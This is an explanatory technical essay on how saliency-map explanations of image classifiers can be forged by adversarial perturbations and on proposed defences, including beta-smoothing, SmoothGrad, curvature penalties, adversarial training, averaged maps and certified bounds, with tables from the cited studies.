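An attacker can realistically have full access when the system runs an unmodified public network such as CLIP, whose weights anyone can download. The company that built the system also has full access, and its employees may too. But many companies retrain a public network on their own data, so an outsider has only the public weights, which are similar to the system's but not the same.

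Vitrack Tamam and colleagues assume that each query returns the map along with the full output, and consider this realistic because deployed systems increasingly include explanations. Such systems exist, but many would return less than AttaXAI needs. A user may see only the top few classes, with rounded percentages, and a coloured heat map with 256 levels. If the brightest pixel has 100 times the average relevance, one level is worth about 0.4 times the average. Rounding would then hide small improvements at a single pixel, though some would still be detectable in the sum over all 50,176 pixels.

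Sending 50,000 nearly identical images is also easy to notice. At one image per second, it takes almost 14 hours, and the owner of an online service could limit the rate or charge for each query. The attacker's best option is to buy the same product, query that copy in private and send only the finished image to the victim. Someone who intercepts scans inside a hospital, as in the penetration test with the Raspberry Pi, is in a weaker position because the map may appear only on the radiologist's screen.

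Access to the final output is also enough to attack written explanations. *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023) recolours parts of a photograph to change a model's written explanation while keeping its prediction of the activity the same. The recolouring is not limited to small changes, so the attack is not designed to meet the third of the 2019 conditions.

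Some systems return no map, and if nobody computes one, the attacker has nothing to forge. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, therefore analyse attacks according to whether people assess the input, the output and the explanation. The owner of such a system may still compute maps internally, for instance to detect adversarial examples or to audit the system later. The attacker then has a reason to forge a map but can't evaluate the map term.

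The remaining option is to train or download a replacement network and hope that an image made for it also works on the real one. Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023), in *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, warn that for attacks on the label this often fails because the two networks differ too much, and that training a replacement takes a lot of resources. *Stealthy Query Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* uses transfer between networks to find promising images and the real system's scores to guide the search. It attacks the label and the map together, for CAM and gradient maps on four networks.

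Producing a chosen map this way is probably harder than causing a wrong label. For a wrong label, the attacker only needs a wrong class to score highest, whereas a target map constrains every pixel. The attacker also has to guess the explanation method, and images made to manipulate one method's maps rarely work on another's. X-Shift's images disturbed the maps of other CLIP models, but nobody measured whether the highlight moved to the intended concept. One could test this by making an image on a replacement network and comparing the real system's map of it with both the target map and the original map.

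## Defences: smoother explanations, retrained networks and combined maps

A defender can change how the map is computed, retrain the network, or average the maps of several explanation methods. How well these defences appear to work depends on the test. The easy test takes an image manipulated by an attacker who didn't know about the defence and checks whether the defence restores the original map. In the hard test, the attacker knows the defence and attacks the defended map directly. The hard test matters more because attackers can learn about a published defence. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, note that similar defences for protecting the predicted label failed once attackers adapted to them.

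### Smoothing the map but not the classifier

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing in 2019. The network still classifies the image with ReLU, but the defender computes the map on a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus instead. Attackers also use a softplus copy, with β between 10 and 100. The defender sets β to about 1, so that crossing a ReLU kink hardly affects the map. In the two-pixel network from earlier, the step that reverses the ReLU map changes each entry of the smoothed map by only 0.005 at β = 1.

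SmoothGrad, an older method for removing speckle from gradient maps, keeps ReLU. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. If the noise in the two-pixel example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first pixel is brighter in 53% of the noisy copies of (0.51, 0.50), so the average map is (0.53, 0.47). Changing the image to (0.50, 0.51), as the attack does, changes the average map to (0.47, 0.53), while the plain map flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

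Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single neuron, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad give the same explanation if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many copies with a suitable bell-shaped noise. Softplus with β = 1 then has the same effect as noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the neuron's input. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look alike. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

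### A bound on how far the map can move

All the images that receive the same class score form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its own length. For a softplus network and two images x and x′ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

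‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ β · C · d(x, x′),

where d is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. The constant C depends on the weights and grows as the smallest gradient length near the images shrinks.

They conclude that a smaller β provably makes the map more robust. The theorem shows only that a smaller β lowers an upper bound on the change, and that bound may be far larger than any change an attacker could cause. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only if βCd is below 2.

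Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a related bound on the size of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. For one of their small CIFAR-10 networks, with six layers and β = 10, the bound is roughly 10¹³ if every layer has the average weight norm of 11.2. This is far above the average Hessian size they measured, which was 92.

The 2019 theorem covers only the normalised gradient map, not LRP or the other methods. It also requires the class score to stay exactly the same, but real attacks let it change. Its bound depends on the distance between two images along the curved surface where the score is constant, which can be large even when the images are close together. For ReLU itself, β is infinite, so there is no bound.

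The 2020 paper fills some of these gaps. For smooth networks, it bounds the change in the plain gradient along any path, including the straight line between the two images, even if the output changes. For ReLU networks, the squared change is at most the number of kinks on the path times the squared product of the layers' weight norms. This bound adds little, because it is no better than the earlier limit of twice that product once the path crosses four kinks.

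### Recovering the original map

For the easy test, Dombrowski and colleagues took images that they had manipulated to change the unsmoothed map and recomputed the maps with lower and lower β. The maps gradually changed from the target back to the original. This happened with all the explanation methods they considered, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

That is useful against images already in circulation. It is also to be expected, since the search optimised the map at β = 100 and never evaluated it at β = 1.

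### Attacking the smoothed map

The hard test consisted of 100 targeted attacks directly on maps smoothed with β = 0.8, and others on SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than attacked unsmoothed maps did, as measured by MSE, SSIM and PCC, while the images changed by a similar amount or slightly more. The two defences performed about equally well.

However, the supplement shows that most of the attacks on β-smoothed maps used fewer steps and a lower learning rate than the attacks on unsmoothed maps. The last column gives the number of steps times the learning rate for the unsmoothed map, divided by the same product for the smoothed map.

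| Explanation method | Attack on the unsmoothed map | Attack on the β-smoothed map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,500 steps at 0.001 | 500 steps at 0.00025 | 12 |
| Gradient × input | 1,500 steps at 0.001 | 500 steps at 0.00025 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 500 steps at 0.005 | 200 steps at 0.0025 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1,500 steps at 0.001 | 500 steps at 0.0005 | 6 |
| PatternAttribution | 1,500 steps at 0.002 | 500 steps at 0.0005 | 12 |
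| LRP | 1,500 steps at 0.0002 | 1,500 steps at 0.0002 | 1 |

This may make the defence look stronger than it is, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. How far the image moves also depends on the slope of the loss, and the images moved at least as far as before. LRP maps also became harder to manipulate, even though the attack settings were identical. For SmoothGrad, the attack on gradient maps used three times the original learning rate, and SmoothGrad held up about as well as β-smoothing. There is no record of how these attacks progressed, so it is unclear whether more steps would have reached the target.

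The attacks were also all additive, meaning that they add a number to each pixel value, as the 2019 attack does. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed explanations are robust mainly against attacks of this kind. They could still manipulate the smoothed maps by combining additive changes with non-additive ones, such as the slight pixel shifts used in one variant of ADV². They also describe settings in which smoothed explanations are worse than the plain gradient map.

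### What a smoothed map explains

β-smoothing leaves the classifier's accuracy untouched, but the map describes a network that nobody uses to classify anything. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that this defeats the purpose of an explanation.

The objection gets stronger as β falls. As β approaches zero, the slope of every neuron approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the image, so all images get the same gradient map for a given class. An attacker couldn't manipulate such a map, but it would also be useless as an explanation. At β = 1 the map still varies with the image, but according to the 2019 supplement, gradient maps at low β start to look like those of guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. Since guided backpropagation maps depend so little on the network's weights, some of the added stability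 may arise because the smoothed maps also depend less on them.

The copy could even help an attacker. The attack has to keep the ReLU network's output constant, but the map now comes from the copy, which computes a different function. A perturbation could therefore change the copy's output considerably without a user noticing. Comparing the copy's output before and after an attack would show whether this happens.

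This objection applies less to SmoothGrad, because every map it averages comes from the deployed network. But those maps describe the network's behaviour on noisy copies of the image, which may differ from its behaviour on the image the user submitted.

### Retraining for lower curvature

If the deployed network is itself smooth, the map and the prediction can come from the same function. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tried three changes to training. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Softplus replaces ReLU from the start, so the classifier uses it too. The third change adds to the training loss a penalty on the size of the Hessian.

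Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The method instead multiplies the Hessian by a random vector, which takes about two backward passes. The squared length of the result equals the squared size of the Hessian on average. A single random vector per image gave an error of only about 6%.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in many variants and put the gradient maps of each through the noise test described earlier.

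| Training | Accuracy | PCC of maps before and after noise |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty of 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.90 |

Moderate settings do not reduce accuracy compared with the first row, and weight decay improves it. Strong settings do reduce accuracy, which fell to 72% with the heaviest weight decay and β = 0.5. A Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁶ also helped other explanation methods, with a PCC of 0.82 for integrated gradients and 0.98 for LRP.

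Choosing a low β does not guarantee protection in a retrained network, because training could undo its effect. A network with β = 10 can be rewritten as one with β = 1 and identical outputs by multiplying the first layer's weights by ten, dividing the last layer's by ten and rescaling the biases. Dombrowski and colleagues point this out, but found that training did not learn this rescaling.

The bigger limitation is that they tested these networks only with random noise, although they call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". For small changes, an attacker who follows the direction of strongest curvature can move a gradient map up to about 55 (√3,072) times as far as typical noise of the same length. A PCC of 0.73 under noise is therefore weak evidence of how the network would fare under a targeted attack.

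*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) starts from the same geometry and also aims for smoother gradients. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, it penalises only the largest curvature of the surface, whereas the Hessian penalty acts roughly on all curvatures at once. Penalising the largest curvature is the more direct defence because that is the curvature an attacker would exploit. The paper also suggests that smoothness may affect whether an attack on one explanation method also works on others.

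Wicker and colleagues tested training with softplus and a Hessian penalty against a targeted attack, though on financial records rather than images. The attacker tried to move gender, a sensitive attribute, into the five features with the highest scores. On income data, networks with ordinary training were vulnerable, as were networks trained with an older penalty on differences between gradients. Wicker and colleagues' own training method, which also provides formal guarantees, produced the most robust networks.

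### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training alters each training image so that the network is likely to misclassify it, then trains the network to classify it correctly. It is meant to protect the label, so any benefit to the saliency map is a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues, who built ADV², retrained RTS, a network that predicts saliency maps, with ADV² images to make the maps of attacked images differ visibly from normal ones. This difference helps a user spot a false label. In targeted manipulation the label is correct, so the defender would instead want the map to stay the same.

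Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that ordinary adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under random noise but worsened their relative output stability. This measure is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, taken over altered images that keep their label, so lower values are better. To correct this, they added a block that slightly blurs the activations from the network's first convolutional or residual block.

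| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

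The stability figures are for gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues write that blurring restores stability, but the ordinary network's maps are still the most stable on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 blurring recovers almost none of the lost stability. The drop in accuracy, 10 to 30 percentage points, is by far the largest among the defences tested on images.

The trade-off may also be partly an artefact of the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits change less. If the map used to change by 10 units when the logits changed by 1, and now changes by 7 when they change by 0.5, the ratio rises from 10 to 14 even though the map has become more stable.

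A network whose label is robust may still have a saliency map that is easy to change. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) analyse a training objective closely related to adversarial training. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that in the limit of many neurons, much data and small perturbations, this objective favours classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values, which explains why the maps are sparse. But small gradients can still change direction abruptly from one image to the next.

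Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate the maps. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.14 with adversarial training and blurring. They did not attack the explanations, and if such maps turn out to be easy to forge, the extra trust would help the attacker.

### Averaging several explanation methods

Images that fool one explanation method rarely fool another, so Rieger and Hansen average several. They normalise the LRP, guided backpropagation and gradient maps of an image so that each sums to one, then show the user the mean. The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, but the defence requires computing three maps instead of one. They left out integrated gradients because it takes about thirty times as much computation.

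They support the idea with a standard result about averages. If a true explanation exists, the squared error of the average map is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual maps. This is correct, but it doesn't show that averaging protects against attacks, because an attacker who pulls all three maps to the target also pulls the average there.

The experiment is more informative because the attacker knew the network, the three methods and their weights in the average. Rieger and Hansen attacked 100 images on VGG-16, with another image's map as the target. They also subtracted the similarity to the target that existed before the attack, which makes their scores easier to interpret than those of the 2019 experiment.

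| Map attacked | Increase in PCC with the target | Increase in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | MSE between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average was clearly harder to manipulate than any single method, but the attack still raised its correlation with the target from 0.1 to 0.64. The attack on the average also changed the images least. Rieger and Hansen take this as a further sign of robustness, but it also means that the attacker could have changed the images more.

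It was easier for the attacker to empty a square in the middle of the map. The averaged map kept 14% of the relevance there, compared with 1% to 6% in the single maps. A user would still see a mostly empty square, which would be enough to hide a revealing detail such as the letter tag in the bone-age example.

The three methods also don't contribute equally to the average. Judging by the changes in MSE and PCC, scores vary almost twice as much in guided backpropagation maps as in gradient maps, so guided backpropagation probably influences the average most, even though its maps are only weakly linked to the network. Each map comes from the deployed network, but the average has no clear meaning because a pixel's score is no longer a derivative or a share of the class score.

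### Proving that no attack exists

The evidence for all the defences so far is that attacks on them failed, but a better attack might succeed. Wicker and colleagues calculate limits that no attack can exceed if it changes each pixel by at most ε. They work out the range of values each pixel can take and follow these ranges through the network. For example, if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution lies between 0.8 and 1.2. They do this for the forward pass and then for the backward pass, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the gradient map. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

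To rule out a target map, they find the map closest to it within these limits. Suppose the two entries of a map must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and the attacker wants (1, 0). The closest permitted map is (0.3, 0.6), with an MSE of 0.425. If a successful attack requires an MSE of at most 0.04, no attack within ε can succeed, however the attacker searches. The guarantee also covers attacks that change the network's output.

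Failing to rule out an attack doesn't mean that one exists, because the calculated limits are wider than the true ones. On chest X-rays from a benchmark of small medical images, Wicker and colleagues could not certify an ordinary network, even though it withstood the attacks they tried. They obtained useful guarantees only for networks trained to keep the limits narrow. This training pushes a network toward behaving linearly around each training image.

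These networks were very small. Those for MNIST's handwritten digits were a fully connected network with two layers of 128 neurons and a convolutional network with four layers. The images had at most 2,352 input values, compared with 150,528 for the ImageNet photographs in the 2019 experiment. On MNIST, accuracy fell by two percentage points for every 0.01 of ε used in training. On the medical images, accuracy fell by 5% for skin lesions and 3% for chest X-rays, with guarantees tested at ε = 0.025, or about 6 levels out of 255.

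The targets were squares of 5 by 5 pixels near the corners. For the fully connected network, Wicker and colleagues certified that no image produces a map similar to these targets. But the guarantee depends on the measure of similarity. If the MSE is an average over all 784 pixels of the raw map, a map showing exactly the target square at three times its strength has an error of 0.128, above their threshold of 0.04. It would count as a failed attack, although a user who sees normalised maps couldn't tell it from the target. Wicker and colleagues discuss cosine similarity, which ignores overall strength, in an appendix.

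*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers guarantees for any explanation method, without access to the network's internals. It simplifies and smooths the maps so that certifying them becomes a segmentation problem, in which each pixel belongs to a category such as "important" or "unimportant". Randomised smoothing generally involves adding noise to many copies of the image and recording how often each pixel counts as important. If a large enough majority of the copies agree on a pixel's category, a small change to the image can't change the majority result.

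If a pixel counts as important in 99% of copies with a noise level of 0.25, the standard formula gives a guarantee for perturbations up to a length of 0.58. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each colour value by less than half a level out of 255. Many of the perturbations in the 2019 experiment had a length of 6 or more. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also blur the map and make it harder for the network to recognise the image.
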